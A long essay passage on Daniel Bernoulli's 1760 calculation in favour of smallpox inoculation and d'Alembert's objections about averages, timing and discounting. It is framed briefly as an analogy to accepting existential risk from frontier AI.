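# Accepting a small immediate risk of catastrophe for large, widely spread benefits: from smallpox inoculation to frontier AI

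## Smallpox inoculation and the choice it posed

Smallpox inoculation was the deliberate infection of a healthy person with matter from a smallpox sore. It usually caused a mild case and left the person immune for life, but a few people died from it, normally within weeks. People therefore had to choose whether to accept a small chance of disaster now for a large benefit spread over many people and many years. In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to settle the question by calculation and concluded in favour of inoculation. The French mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert also favoured it, but he denied that such a calculation could settle the question. The same kind of choice arose again with the first atomic bomb test and with particle colliders.

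A family that declined inoculation still lived among smallpox, so it was choosing between a small danger at a known date and a larger one at an unknown date. But a family that declined had not brought the danger on itself, and some people thought this mattered a great deal. Immanuel Kant raised the point in 1797, as Hervé recounts in *Kant à l'épreuve de l'inoculation de la petite vérole* (2024). Kant wrote that a sailor who risks his life at sea at least does not make the storm, whereas a person who chooses inoculation gives himself the illness that may kill him. Kant asked whether this was permissible and published no answer.

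In 2026 people ask a similar question about frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The hoped-for benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, would reach many people. But some researchers and some leaders of the top AI companies see a chance that more capable systems will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A company that goes ahead with a stronger model accepts some of that risk on behalf of people it has not asked. If it waits, or a government makes it wait, the benefits come later, and some of the people who might have had them will have died.

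### The disease and the operation

Smallpox caught in the ordinary way, known as natural smallpox, spread through direct contact and through droplets from an infected person's breath (*Two centuries of vaccination*). It was probably the most lethal single disease in eighteenth-century Britain, according to *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities* (Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz, 2015). The London records analysed in *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* (Krylova and Earn, 2020) list more than 320,000 smallpox deaths since 1664. Many survivors were left blind or scarred for life, but they very rarely caught the disease again.

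Estimates of the share of patients who died vary. Krylova and Earn give 5% to 25%, occasionally more. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004), a reprint of Bernoulli's memoir with a modern introduction by Sally Blower, gives 20% to 30%. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how deadly the disease was. Bernoulli knew of epidemics that killed over a third of patients and others that killed one in 40. The risk also varied with age. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) reports that smallpox was least deadly at about fifteen and deadlier for small children and older adults.

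Contemporaries thought nearly everyone had to go through smallpox. In *The History of Inoculation*, an English version of his 1754 memoir, the French academician Charles-Marie de La Condamine estimated that only one in many hundreds of those who grew up within reach of infection never caught it. This may have been roughly right for adults but was misleading for newborns, since many died of something else first. Using a mortality table from Breslau and fatality records from Verona, Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that about 67% of people born would catch smallpox, at an average age of just under seven. The rest died without having had it, at an average age of a little over two.

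People believed smallpox was unavoidable, and this shaped what they wanted from inoculation. Eriksen argues in *Cure or Protection?* (2013) that for most of the century inoculation's main purpose was to get the patient through the disease as safely as possible. Getting rid of smallpox altogether became a clear aim only towards the century's end.

La Condamine describes the method English surgeons had come to prefer. The patient spent some days on a light diet, took purges, and was sometimes bled. The surgeon then made a cut no more than an inch long in each upper arm, barely through the skin. He laid a thread soaked in matter from a ripe pustule in each cut and took it out after about forty hours. Fever began on the sixth or seventh day and usually eased when the spots came out, a day or so later. Some patients had only one or two spots, or none.

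There were many other ways to inoculate. In China the operator put cotton dusted with powdered scabs up a child's nose, and in Constantinople Greek women pricked the skin in several places with a needle. Welsh schoolboys rubbed or pricked smallpox matter into their own skin and paid the boy who supplied it two or three pence, which they called buying the smallpox.

Physicians had theories about why inoculated smallpox was milder, but immunology did not yet exist. Inoculated patients had real smallpox and could infect others, so English practitioners isolated them for two weeks or more. Edward Jenner's vaccine, which used the related and much safer cowpox, arrived only in 1796, long after Bernoulli and d'Alembert had written about inoculation.

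### From Constantinople to London and Paris

People in parts of Asia and Africa had long practiced inoculation before European physicians took much notice. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, a smallpox survivor and the wife of the English ambassador in Constantinople, brought the practice to London. The embassy surgeon, Charles Maitland, inoculated her son in Turkey in 1718 and her daughter in England in 1721, according to *Vaccines Through Centuries*. Krylova and Earn date the daughter's inoculation to April of that year. A trial on six condemned criminals followed, and in 1722 the Princess of Wales had two of her daughters inoculated.

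France nearly followed at once. Several physicians in Paris approved of inoculation in 1723, and the Regent, the Duke of Orléans, favoured trials in the hospitals. But the Regent died, and a thesis at the medical school denounced inoculation as a crime, its practitioners as impostors and its patients as dupes. French interest lapsed for some thirty years.

It revived with La Condamine's memoir of 24 April 1754. Much of the memoir answers objections, several of them religious, but its lasting contribution was to present the decision as a comparison of two risks. La Condamine wrote that a father runs a risk whether or not he inoculates his son. If he waits, he has 9 chances in 70, or more than one in eight, of eventually losing the boy to smallpox, compared with one chance in 376 of losing him if he has him inoculated. Waiting is about fifty times as risky, and La Condamine did not see how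 a reasonable father could hesitate.

### How often inoculation killed

The figure of 1 in 376 was a campaigner's total, and other counts were much worse. Hervé puts the death rate from inoculation between roughly 1 in 50 and 1 in 400, compared with 10% to 20% for natural smallpox.

La Condamine's examples cover most of that range. In Boston, inoculators operated on 300 people of all ages, including pregnant women, in hot weather and during an epidemic. He counted five deaths, or 1 in 60, and mentioned a higher figure of 1 in 49. In Carolina in 1738, eight of a thousand people inoculated died. A London hospital and three other practitioners together lost six of 1,809 patients, or about 1 in 300. The royal surgeon John Ranby reported more than a thousand inoculations without a death, but he had taken only young, healthy patients. La Condamine was also quick to blame deaths on other causes,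 such as an infection the patient had already caught. He may sometimes have been right, but nobody could tell in any individual case.

Modern accounts tend towards the higher estimates of the risk. Krylova and Earn put deaths at up to 2% of those inoculated in the early years in England, when practitioners cut deeply, and *Vaccines Through Centuries* gives 1% to 2%. The light incisions that made the operation much safer date from 1762, after Bernoulli and d'Alembert had given their views.

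So even on the bad figures, a person who caught natural smallpox was several times more likely to die than a person who was inoculated. But everyone who was inoculated ran the risk of the operation, while only people who caught smallpox risked dying from it, so a fair comparison also has to include the chance of catching the disease and when that would happen. La Condamine had only rough estimates of these, and Bernoulli took up this part of the problem.

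### Bernoulli, d'Alembert and the order of events

Bernoulli, best known for his work on the motion of fluids, was well placed to do so because he came from a family of mathematicians and had trained as a physician. He taught anatomy and physiology at Basel before becoming professor of physics there in 1750. La Condamine and another academician, Pierre Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, drew him into the inoculation question, and La Condamine sent him data on smallpox and on the safety of the operation.

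D'Alembert was the scientific editor of the French *Encyclopédie* and also wrote articles on chance for it. In one from 1754, he gave the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin as 2/3. *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics* points out that the correct answer is 3/4. His doubts about applying probability to human decisions do not depend on this error, so it is not a reason to dismiss him. He and Bernoulli had already quarrelled over the mathematics of a vibrating string and over a puzzle about gambling.

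The order of events in the dispute is confusing because Bernoulli wrote two papers and the longer one took six years to appear. He was in Basel throughout, and others read his work aloud in Paris. On 16 April 1760 the astronomer Jérôme Lalande read the shorter paper, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l’inoculation*, at a public session of the Academy of Sciences. It left out the mathematics, and the *Mercure de France* printed it in June. On 30 April La Condamine began reading the full memoir, with its equations and tables, to a closed session.

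D'Alembert replied publicly on 12 November 1760 and printed his criticism in 1761, in the second volume of his *Opuscules mathématiques*. The Academy did not publish Bernoulli's full memoir until 1766, so for about five years people outside the Academy could read the criticism but not the memoir. The delay let Bernoulli add some answers in 1765, but he remained furious. In a 1768 letter to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, which Dietz and Heesterbeek print, he complained that d'Alembert had seen the memoir only as a member of the Academy and should have left it alone until it was public. He said he had resolved to read nothing more by d'Alembert. D'Alembert continued his criticism with a version for general readers in 1767 and further memoirs in 1768.

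### Expected value, risk aversion and time preference

Three ideas, all of them in modern vocabulary, make the dispute much easier to follow.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a patient can count on 20 more years of life. An operation would raise this to 24 years, but it kills one patient in a hundred on the spot. Measured in years, the expected value of the operation is

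0.99 × 24 + 0.01 × 0 = 23.76 years,

against 20 years for refusing. By this standard the patient should accept, and it isn't close. If 100,000 such patients had the operation, about 1,000 of them would die at once, and the whole group would still live about 23.76 years on average. No individual patient, however, gets 23.76 years. Each of them gets either 24 or none.

Risk aversion means preferring a surer outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. Given a choice between a certain 20 years of life and a coin toss that gives 40 years on heads and immediate death on tails, a risk-averse person takes the certain 20, although both options have an expected value of 20 years. The degree of aversion can be modeled by assuming that the worth of a life to a person grows more slowly than its length, for instance as the square root of the number of years. The coin toss is then worth half the square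 root of 40, or about 3.16, which is also the worth of a certain 10 years. Such a person would prefer any guaranteed span longer than 10 years to the coin toss.

Bernoulli had examined this kind of reasoning in his 1738 memoir on the measurement of risk. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Bernoulli, Daniel*, counts the memoir among his most interesting. It dealt with a coin game whose expected winnings are infinite, though no sensible person would pay much to play it. Bernoulli explained this by arguing that the richer a person is, the less an extra coin matters to them.

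Time preference means giving less weight to a good or a harm because it comes later. Unlike risk aversion, it applies even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose someone could give up one year of life now for three extra years that begin thirty years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the three later years are worth 3 ÷ 1.03³⁰, or about 1.24 present years (treating all three as if they came at the thirty-year mark), so the exchange is a good one. At 5% they are worth only about 0.69 present years, so a fairly small change in the discount rate makes the same exchange a bad one.

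Calculating an average length of life involves no such discounting. In his short paper of 1760, Bernoulli wrote that these calculations give "a price equal to each year of life", whether the year comes at the beginning or at the end.

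## Bernoulli's calculation in favour of inoculation

In his short paper in the *Mercure de France*, Bernoulli assumed for the sake of argument that inoculation killed one in every hundred people who had it. He said this figure exaggerated the danger three or four times, which puts his own estimate between 1 in 300 and 1 in 400, and a little earlier he had called the risk nil or as good as nil. If inoculation was worth having even at that higher risk, nobody needed to settle how many people it really killed.

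He doubted that inoculation was dangerous, because children died so often anyway. He reckoned that about 700 out of 20,000 four-year-olds died each year, or roughly 60 a month. If the illness from inoculation lasted a month, about 1 child in 333 would die during it whether or not the operation did any harm (an English translation misprints this as 1 in 133). If it lasted a fortnight, about 1 in 660 would die, close to the 1 in 593 who had died at the London inoculation hospital over four years.

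Bernoulli was right to want a baseline, since a count of deaths after an operation means little without one. But his comparison is weaker than he thought, because inoculators often picked healthy patients, who should have died less often than children in general, and the hospital took people of other ages. The losses in Boston and Carolina were also far too high for baseline deaths to explain.

To settle the matter, he proposed a public trial. A hospital for orphans would inoculate every child unless there was a medical reason not to, and publish its registers each year. He expected the practice to become common in France within ten years. The only drawback he foresaw was that frightened poor mothers might leave fewer babies there in the first year.

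### Fourteen inoculations

Bernoulli then asked his readers to imagine that fourteen diseases caused all deaths, each as deadly as smallpox and each preventable by its own inoculation. He presumably chose fourteen because smallpox caused about one death in thirteen or fourteen. Each inoculation would kill one person in a hundred. Since the diseases were alike in everything that mattered, he argued, a person had to accept all the inoculations or refuse them all.

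Someone who accepted them all would have to survive fourteen operations in a row, and the chance of that is

0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87.

So 13 people in 100 would die, and the other 87 would never be ill again and would all reach the end of old age. Bernoulli compared this with ordinary life, in which a quarter to a third of all children, or more, died in their first year alone. The 13 deaths were hardly half of that.

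Fourteen operations that each carry a 1% risk of death would kill about 13 people in 100, slightly fewer than 14 because each operation can kill only those who survived the earlier ones. Sixty-nine would kill half the group. Even at the risk Bernoulli believed in, fourteen operations would kill between three and five people in 100. Anyone who accepts a risk because it is small therefore needs to know how many more times the same reasoning will apply. Bernoulli's fourteen risks were worth taking because each removed a fourteenth of all mortality, but fourteen equal risks taken for trivial benefits would kill just as many people.

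It also matters whether people face a risk separately or together. Inoculation was an independent risk, meaning that it struck each patient separately, so a large town could count on losing about 13% of its people. A shared risk kills everyone or no one. If a town ran fourteen shared risks of 1% each, the arithmetic would be the same, but there would be a 0.87 chance that everybody lived and a 0.13 chance that nobody did. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but in the second there may be no survivors to benefit.

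The thought experiment has an obvious gap as an argument for smallpox inoculation. Nobody in 1760 could have the other thirteen inoculations, so a child protected from smallpox still faced everything else. Bernoulli answered that if Providence had not granted the whole of this good, that was no reason to refuse the part it did offer. This answer is fair if smallpox inoculation was worth its own risk, but to show that it was, he had to work out how much harm smallpox alone did.

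He gave a rough answer in the same paper. He assumed that all children caught smallpox at about age five, when other diseases had already killed 5 of every 13. If smallpox killed one of the remaining eight, it would kill one of the original 13, which matched the burial lists. These victims would already have lived about a seventh of an average life, so smallpox destroyed six-sevenths of an eighth, or 3/28, of all the years people could have lived. He said that preventing this loss in France would save about 60,000 people a year and could double the population in a century. The doubling does not follow from his own figures. He put the population at 18 million, and 60,000 a year is a third of one per cent of that, which compounds to about 40% in a hundred years. His figure of 3/28, or 10.7%, turned out to be very nearly right.

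### The model

Bernoulli's full memoir replaces the rough estimate with a calculation for every year of age. He started from a table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled from burial records in Breslau. The table begins with 1,000 children aged one and shows how many were still alive at each later age. Bernoulli also needed the number of newborns that would leave 1,000 alive at age one. Another writer had put it at 1,238, and French figures implied 1,368, so he chose 1,300.

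Halley's table covers deaths from all causes. To separate out smallpox, Bernoulli assumed that, at every age, the disease infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it each year and kills one in eight of those it infects. No statistics by age existed for either number, so he had to guess both (Seal, 1977, *Multiple decrements or competing risks*). He could check the guesses in one way. Together, they imply that smallpox causes about one death in thirteen, which was what several European cities had recorded (Gosztonyi, 2021, *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*).

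In modern notation, let ℓ be the number of people still alive at age a, and s the number of those who have never had smallpox. Let μ be the yearly death rate from all other causes, which may change with age. Then

ds/da = −s/8 − μs

dℓ/da = −s/64 − μℓ.

The first equation holds because people leave the uninfected group either by catching smallpox or by dying of something else. In the second, an eighth of the uninfected catch smallpox each year and an eighth of those die of it, which is s/64, and other causes kill people across the whole population.

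The difficulty is μ, which Bernoulli did not know. He got rid of it by working with x = s/ℓ, the proportion of living people who have never been infected. Other diseases kill the same share of the infected and the uninfected, so they leave this proportion unchanged, and μ drops out:

dx/da = −(x/8)(1 − x/8).

Nobody has had smallpox at birth, so x starts at 1, and the solution is

x = 8 / (1 + 7e^(a/8)).

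At age ten this comes to about 0.315. Halley's table has 661 children alive at that age, so about 208 of them had not yet had smallpox. Jean Trembley reached the same formula without calculus in *Recherches sur la mortalité de la petite vérole*, which he read to the Berlin Academy in 1796. He used ordinary algebra, going forward one step at a time. He got 192 children instead of 208 with steps of a whole year, but matched Bernoulli's number when he used steps of 1/256 of a year.

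Once the smallpox deaths at each age are known, it is possible to work out how many people would be alive without them. Bernoulli put the victims back among the living and let the other diseases kill the usual proportion of them. The number of survivors then rises by a factor of

8e^(a/8) / (1 + 7e^(a/8)),

which is 1 at birth and climbs towards 8/7. The limit makes sense. By adulthood nearly everyone has been through smallpox, and seven people are alive where there would have been eight.

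Here are some of the results, rounded. Bernoulli's column for people never infected stops at age 24, so the last entry in it comes from his formula.

| Age | Alive, with smallpox | Of these, never infected | Alive, without smallpox | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,017 | 17 |
| 5 | 732 | 416 | 780 | 48 |
| 10 | 661 | 208 | 728 | 67 |
| 16 | 622 | 94 | 700 | 78 |
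| 20 | 598 | 56 | 678 | 80 |
| 25 | 565 | 28 | 644 | 79 |

Half of the generation was dead by the age of 11 years and 5 months, whereas without smallpox half would still have been alive at 24 years and 3 months.

### Average life and the break-even risk

Bernoulli compared the two columns of survivors by adding up all the years that the 1,300 children would live in each case. With smallpox the total was 34,605 years, and without it 38,706. Dividing by 1,300 gives an average life of 26 years 7 months in the first case and 29 years 9 months in the second, a gain of 3 years 2 months.

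The calculation so far assumes that inoculation kills no one. Bernoulli then added the risk. If the operation kills one newborn in N, every later number in the smallpox-free column falls by one part in N, and so does the total of years lived. For what he called the very worst case, he took N = 200, which gave an average life of 29 years 7 months. Deaths from inoculation reduced the average by less than two months, and the gain was still about three years.

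He did not put the 1 in 100 of the *Mercure* through the same calculation, but his totals make it easy:

38,706 × 0.99 ≈ 38,319 years, and 38,319 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 29.48 years.

Inoculation would raise the average life by about 2 years 10 months, to nearly 29 years 6 months. It would kill 13 of the 1,300 children, compared with about 100 whom smallpox would have killed without it.

They would mostly be different children, however. Only one newborn in thirteen was going to die of smallpox, so about 12 in 13 of those killed by the operation would not otherwise have died of the disease. Critics had made a similar point to Bernoulli, that many people never caught smallpox at all. In the *Mercure* he granted that inoculating such people was useless to them, and that it would be tyrannical if it put their lives at any risk, but he replied that nobody could tell in advance who they were. He added that his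 critics saw the use of inoculating people who were certain to catch smallpox, although six in seven of those would have recovered anyway. His reply that nobody could tell who would escape smallpox is a good one, but he also relied on the risk being practically nil, which he could not do while supposing that inoculation killed one person in a hundred.

How dangerous would inoculation have to be before it stopped lengthening the average life? This is the break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which accepting and refusing come out equal. Calling it p,

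38,706 × (1 − p) = 34,605, so p ≈ 0.106.

Bernoulli wrote that inoculating newborns did more good than harm as long as it killed fewer than 100 in 943, or about 1 in 9.4. The supposed risk of 1 in 100 is less than a tenth of this threshold, and even the worst rates that inoculators had reported, around 1 in 50, are about a fifth of it.

At the break-even risk, inoculation would kill 138 of the 1,300 newborns to prevent about 100 deaths from smallpox. These balance because Bernoulli counted years of life, and a child who died of smallpox lost more years than a newborn killed by inoculation. Even in a world without smallpox, a newborn could expect fewer than 30 years, since so many babies died of other things. A child who caught smallpox had usually survived the worst of infancy and had about 41 years to lose. Counting deaths instead of years would put the break-even risk at about 1 in 13.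 A risk of 1 in 100 is far below either break-even figure, so the choice of measure made little difference to the decision people faced.

### The interest of the State

Bernoulli thought inoculation would be worth having even at the break-even risk, where it would not lengthen the average life. He calculated that at that risk 1,162 of 1,300 newborns would survive the operation and 909 would reach the age of one, compared with 1,000 if nobody was inoculated. But the gap would close as smallpox killed uninoculated children. At fifteen, 630 would be alive with inoculation and 628 without, and at twenty-five, 576 and 565. Bernoulli wrote that the loss would fall only on "children useless to the State" and that the gain would come at the most valuable age.

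He illustrated this with 1,000 children who have 20,000 years of life to share. Either they all live to twenty and then die, or 500 die in infancy and 500 live to forty, so the average is twenty years in both cases. Bernoulli thought the State should clearly prefer the second, because in the first the population would soon die out. D'Alembert, in *On the Duration of Life* (1768), used almost the same contrast to show instead that equal averages can hide very unequal prospects.

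The *Mercure* paper gives the financial side of the argument. Bernoulli divided the king's revenue of 360 million livres by 18 million subjects and got 20 livres a head each year. A child brought in nothing before the age of sixteen or eighteen, but had to be fed and raised. If only the interest of society counted, he wrote, it would be better if the children who were going to die before sixteen had never been born. In the memoir he called the start of a person's seventeenth year their "civil birth", and estimated that France had 175,000 of these a year and would have 200,000 without smallpox. He rounded the increase up generously to 25,000, from about 22,000 in his own table.

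Such arguments were less odd in 1760 than they are now. Gosztonyi notes that people then treated a country's population as an indicator of its wealth. But the argument about the State rests on a different moral premise from Bernoulli's comparison of averages, which counted a year the same whoever lived it. In the argument about the State, a death matters according to the work, taxes and children lost with the person, minus the remaining cost of the person's upbringing, so a newborn's death matters least.

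Bernoulli knew that his arguments from humanity and from the State's interest were separate. He wrote in the *Mercure* that if smallpox attacked only the old, the political reasons for preventing it would disappear, while the reasons of humanity would stay the same. For smallpox as it was, the two arguments gave nearly the same answer. Inoculation breaks even at a risk of about 11% if judged by the number of people who reach sixteen, and about 12% if judged by the number who reach twenty-five. Both are close to the 10.6% for average life. The State's interest therefore changes the answer only in the narrow band of risks between these figures, which nobody thought realistic. Within that band, it would justify inoculation even though inoculation would kill more children than smallpox did.

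Bernoulli said that princes should protect inoculation by all possible means, and added that the same held for a father and his children. The argument from usefulness cannot support the claim about fathers, because a father does not treat a child as worthless for being under sixteen. The argument from average life might support it if a father ought to decide by averages, which d'Alembert denied.

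### Testing the assumptions

Bernoulli guessed both of his one-eighth rates, for catching smallpox and for dying of it, but the gain in average life depends on them less than it seems to and can be checked roughly without them. In city burial lists, smallpox accounted for about one death in thirteen. According to Dietz and Heesterbeek, a five-year-old in Halley's table could expect 14.5 more years of life than a newborn, or about 41 years. If one person in thirteen loses 41 years, the average loss is 41 ÷ 13, or just under 3 years 2 months, which is Bernoulli's answer. If every victim had instead died at the age of one, when Bernoulli's figures leave 33 years 5 months of life, the average loss would still be more than two and a half years.

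D'Alembert and later mathematicians attacked Bernoulli's assumption that the risk of catching smallpox and the risk of dying once infected stay the same at every age. Trembley tested it on the records of 6,705 smallpox deaths in Berlin. He found that the risk of infection was nearly constant, at a little over one in six each year, but the risk of dying once infected fell from about one in six for the youngest children to one in 120 at age eleven.

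Trembley withdrew these numbers in a short note of 1804, *Éclaircissement relatif au Mémoire sur la mortalité de la petite vérole*, where he wrote that his method of approximation was "worth absolutely nothing" and that he owed the public an apology. When he did the calculation rigorously, the risk of infection varied even more than the risk of death, and the slightest change in his assumptions altered everything. Dietz and Heesterbeek trace the problem to the records, which listed only deaths, from smallpox and from other causes. Two sets of numbers cannot determine three unknowns at every age (the risk of infection, the risk of dying from it and the risk of dying from something else), so something has to be assumed. If few eight-year-olds died of smallpox, they may rarely have caught it, or they may have caught it often and recovered.

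To get around this, Dietz and Heesterbeek took the risk of dying from the Verona records, which gave the patients' ages. They then used 1,455 smallpox deaths in The Hague to estimate the risk of infection, and found that it rose to a peak at about seven. So Bernoulli was wrong about both risks. What this does to his conclusion can be worked out from a relation they derive, in which the average life without smallpox equals the average time a person spends uninfected, plus the chance of ever being infected multiplied by the years left at that point if the infection does not kill. Their figures for these are 5.34 years, 0.668 and 38.8 years:

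5.34 + 0.668 × 38.8 ≈ 31.3 years.

If the average life with smallpox stays at 26 years 7 months, eliminating the disease adds about 4 years 8 months, well above Bernoulli's estimate. The gain is larger because smallpox in Verona killed far more than an eighth of the youngest children it infected. This calculation mixes data from several towns, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that assuming constant risks did not make inoculation look better than it was. With Bernoulli's constants, Dietz and Heesterbeek get an average life of 29 years 8 months without smallpox, one month less than he did.

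There was more reason to worry about the age of the patients. Bernoulli assumed that every child would be inoculated at birth, but the English usually waited until about age five, so most of the evidence on safety came from older patients. He admitted that the operation might be more dangerous for newborns. Trembley thought it natural to suppose so, if inoculated smallpox followed the same pattern by age as natural smallpox. But waiting was dangerous too. On Bernoulli's figures, half of all deaths from smallpox occurred by the age of four and a half. Bernoulli suspected that English inoculators had stopped treating newborns partly to protect their reputation, since the public would blame them for the ordinary deaths of infancy. Given the break-even risk, inoculating newborns would have shortened the average life only if it killed more than 10 in 100 of them.

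Bernoulli also assumed that inoculation gave complete immunity for life, which was close to the truth. His bigger simplification was to assume that everyone would be inoculated. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could no longer sustain itself once about 80% of newborns were immune, and that every inoculation before that point would lower the risk for people who had not been inoculated. Bernoulli's calculation therefore describes a whole population acting together. A single family's gain depended on how many of its neighbours had their children inoculated, and if enough did, the family could refuse the operation and still be safe. This reasoning leaves out the infections that inoculated patients could pass on, which would raise the risk for people who had not been inoculated.

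Bernoulli's model also assumes a steady state, in which a child faces the same risk of infection every year, but smallpox came in waves. Blower, in the commentary to the memoir, describes epidemics every two or three years in London and about every five in medium-sized country towns, while small rural communities had none. A yearly risk of one in eight was much too high for a child who stayed in a remote village, so inoculation offered that child less. Bernoulli also misread Halley's table. He took each entry as the number of people who reached a given birthday, but Seal notes that it is the number between that birthday and the next. The error shifts the ages by about half a year and changes little.

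Dietz and Heesterbeek identify the key assumption in Bernoulli's model as the independence of smallpox from other causes of death. Bernoulli assumed that a child saved from smallpox would then have the same prospects as any other child of that age. If smallpox tended to kill weak children who would soon have died of something else, preventing it would have added fewer years than he thought. If half of its victims were such children and would have gained almost nothing from being spared, the average gain in life would fall from 3 years 2 months to about 1 year 7 months. An operation that killed one newborn in a hundred would shorten average life by three to four months, so inoculation would still be worthwhile by Bernoulli's measure.

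## D'Alembert's objections and how far they hold

D'Alembert accepted that inoculation would probably lengthen the average life, but he denied that this alone was a good enough reason for anyone to have the operation. He set out his reasons for general readers in *Réflexions sur l'inoculation* (1767), which expands his memoir of 1761. His main objections concern the timing of the danger, the difference between a gamble and a sure thing, the State's right to decide for its citizens, and the guilt of a parent whose child dies of the operation.

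### Smallpox deaths at each age

D'Alembert first questioned Bernoulli's figures. In the *Réflexions* he called the two constant rates of one in eight gratuitous. Some physicians held that people were ten times as liable to smallpox in their first ten years as later, and the inoculators themselves said that most children who died before the age of four died of something else. He also thought it exorbitant that, by Bernoulli's rates, smallpox alone would kill two-thirds as many children in the ninth year of life as all other diseases together. His arithmetic is right, since about ten of the thousand children in Halley's table die in that year, and by Bernoulli's rates four of those deaths are due to smallpox and six to other diseases.

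D'Alembert also had a way to avoid guessing. Dietz and Heesterbeek credit him with an alternative method, published in 1761, for working out how many people would survive if one cause of death disappeared. It requires only the number of smallpox deaths at each age. In modern notation, if y people are alive at a given age and smallpox kills v of them a year, the number who would be alive at age a without smallpox is

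y × exp(∫ v/y da),

with the integral running from birth to age a. If v is the number of deaths in Bernoulli's model, this gives exactly Bernoulli's own result, so the two men did not disagree about the mathematics. The advantage of d'Alembert's method is that nobody has to know how many people caught smallpox and recovered. It works for other causes of death too, though it still assumes that those saved from smallpox die of other things at the ordinary rate. Its weakness in 1761 was that hardly anyone had recorded smallpox deaths by age.

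D'Alembert also objected to relying on the average life, noting in his memoir of 1761 that a newborn's prospects could be measured in two ways. According to a table in the naturalist Buffon's *Histoire naturelle*, the average life was about 26 years, but half of all newborns were dead by about the age of eight. Bernoulli had attributed the gap between Buffon's numbers and his own to a misprint, and d'Alembert was annoyed that Bernoulli still said so in his printed memoir after reading the explanation. The choice of measure affects how large the benefit of inoculation appears. On Bernoulli's figures, eliminating smallpox adds a little over three years to the average life but nearly thirteen years to the age by which half of a generation has died. Both measures favour inoculation, and neither is obviously the right measure of its benefit.

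D'Alembert granted that good registers would one day settle the figures. He then asked what anyone would learn from the difference between two averages, even if it were exact.

### A danger this month and a gain in old age

Supporters of inoculation usually said that natural smallpox killed one in seven or eight of those who reached age four, and inoculation one in 300, so waiting was forty times as dangerous. D'Alembert objected that the operation's risk lasts a fortnight or a month, while the risk of smallpox is spread over a lifetime. He then gave the opponents of inoculation a better argument than any he had seen them use. At Bernoulli's rates, smallpox kills 1 in 64 of the uninfected each year, or 1 in 768 each month. If inoculation kills 1 in 300 within the month, waiting is safer this month and every month after, so there is never a right time to be inoculated.

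D'Alembert also saw the flaw in this comparison. A person who is inoculated runs the risk once, whereas a person who waits runs a smaller risk every month. A fair comparison has to add up all the later risks, which he thought required three numbers for each future year: the chance of dying of smallpox at that age, the chance of living that long, and a weight for how much a danger that far away matters. Mortality tables gave the second number fairly well, but the first was poorly known. He thought the third almost impossible to determine, because someone who will die of smallpox in twenty years has twenty years to enjoy first, and hardly any two people would value those years alike. He wrote that some people might value twenty assured years so much that accepting a 1 in 500 chance of death now in order to live forty would be a bad bargain.

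The third number is what economists now call a discount factor. D'Alembert was right that nobody can look it up in a table, but to make a decision we only need to know whether a person's discount rate is above or below the rate at which the choice changes. His bargain of forty years against twenty is bad only for somebody who discounts future years of life at more than about 36% a year, which is hard to believe of anyone who plans ahead at all.

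In his notes of 1761, D'Alembert put the choice in symbols. Someone who can expect to live *a* more years has an operation that kills one patient in *n*, and survivors can expect *a* + *c* years. The patient therefore stakes *a*/*n* years within the month to gain *c* years that come only after the first *a*. D'Alembert thought the stake should count for more than *a*/*n* because the danger was so close, and the gain for less than *c* because it was distant and would come in the infirmity of old age. He said one could only guess by how much.

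Take Bernoulli's newborn, with a = 26.6 and c = 3.1, and suppose the operation kills one in a hundred. The stake is 0.266 years, or a little over three months, and the gain is nearly twelve times as large. If only the gain is discounted, the two are equal when

3.1 ÷ (1 + r)^26.6 = 0.266, so r ≈ 9.7% a year.

This is too favourable to refusal, though. The years at stake are also spread over the next quarter of a century, so discounting shrinks them as well. If v is the worth now of a year of life that comes one year later, the condition becomes

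0.99 × (1 − v^29.7) = 1 − v^26.6,

which gives a rate of about 14% a year. If the operation kills only one in 300, the rate is about 20%. So even on d'Alembert's own description of the choice, a person would have to care very little about the future to refuse.

The description is also misleading because it places the whole gain at the end of life. The rise from 26.6 to 29.7 years is an average. On Bernoulli's figures, about one child in thirteen would gain some forty years from the disappearance of smallpox, starting on the day it would have killed him, and the rest would gain nothing. Half of the smallpox deaths occurred before the age of four and a half. Smallpox killed 1 in 64 of those not yet infected each year, so within about eight months it had killed as many of the uninoculated as the operation killed at the start, and at every later age more of the inoculated were alive.

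Discounting the years in Bernoulli's two columns of survivors one by one at 14% a year still leaves a newborn's break-even risk between 5 and 6 in 100. Even at a rate of 100%, where a year of life is worth half as much if it comes a year later, inoculation is still worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 100. Bernoulli should have accounted for time, as d'Alembert argued, but doing so would not have changed his conclusion.

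D'Alembert came close to this reply himself. In the second part of the *Réflexions* he offered what he thought was a more convincing calculation in favour of inoculation, based on how long a person has to wait before natural smallpox becomes as dangerous as the operation. About 20,000 people died in Paris each year. If a fourteenth of them died of smallpox, the disease killed some 1,400 of the city's 700,000 inhabitants, or one in 500 a year and one in 6,000 a month. At least half of the inhabitants had already had smallpox, so the risk for the rest was at least one in 3,000 a month. According to English lists, 1,200 carefully chosen patients had been inoculated without a death. If the operation's risk was one in 1,200, waiting three months was more dangerous. D'Alembert thought that for most people dying within one month was much the same as dying within three, so they should prefer the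 risk that freed them from smallpox for good.

By the same method, it takes ten months to make up a risk of 1 in 300 and two and a half years to make up a risk of 1 in 100. These periods are longer than those from Bernoulli's rates because d'Alembert mixed all ages together and deliberately counted too many people as still at risk. The list of 1,200 patients is weak evidence because it could not establish a risk as low as 1 in 1,200. If the true risk had been 1 in 400, there would still have been about one chance in twenty of seeing no deaths among them.

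### The lottery of long lives

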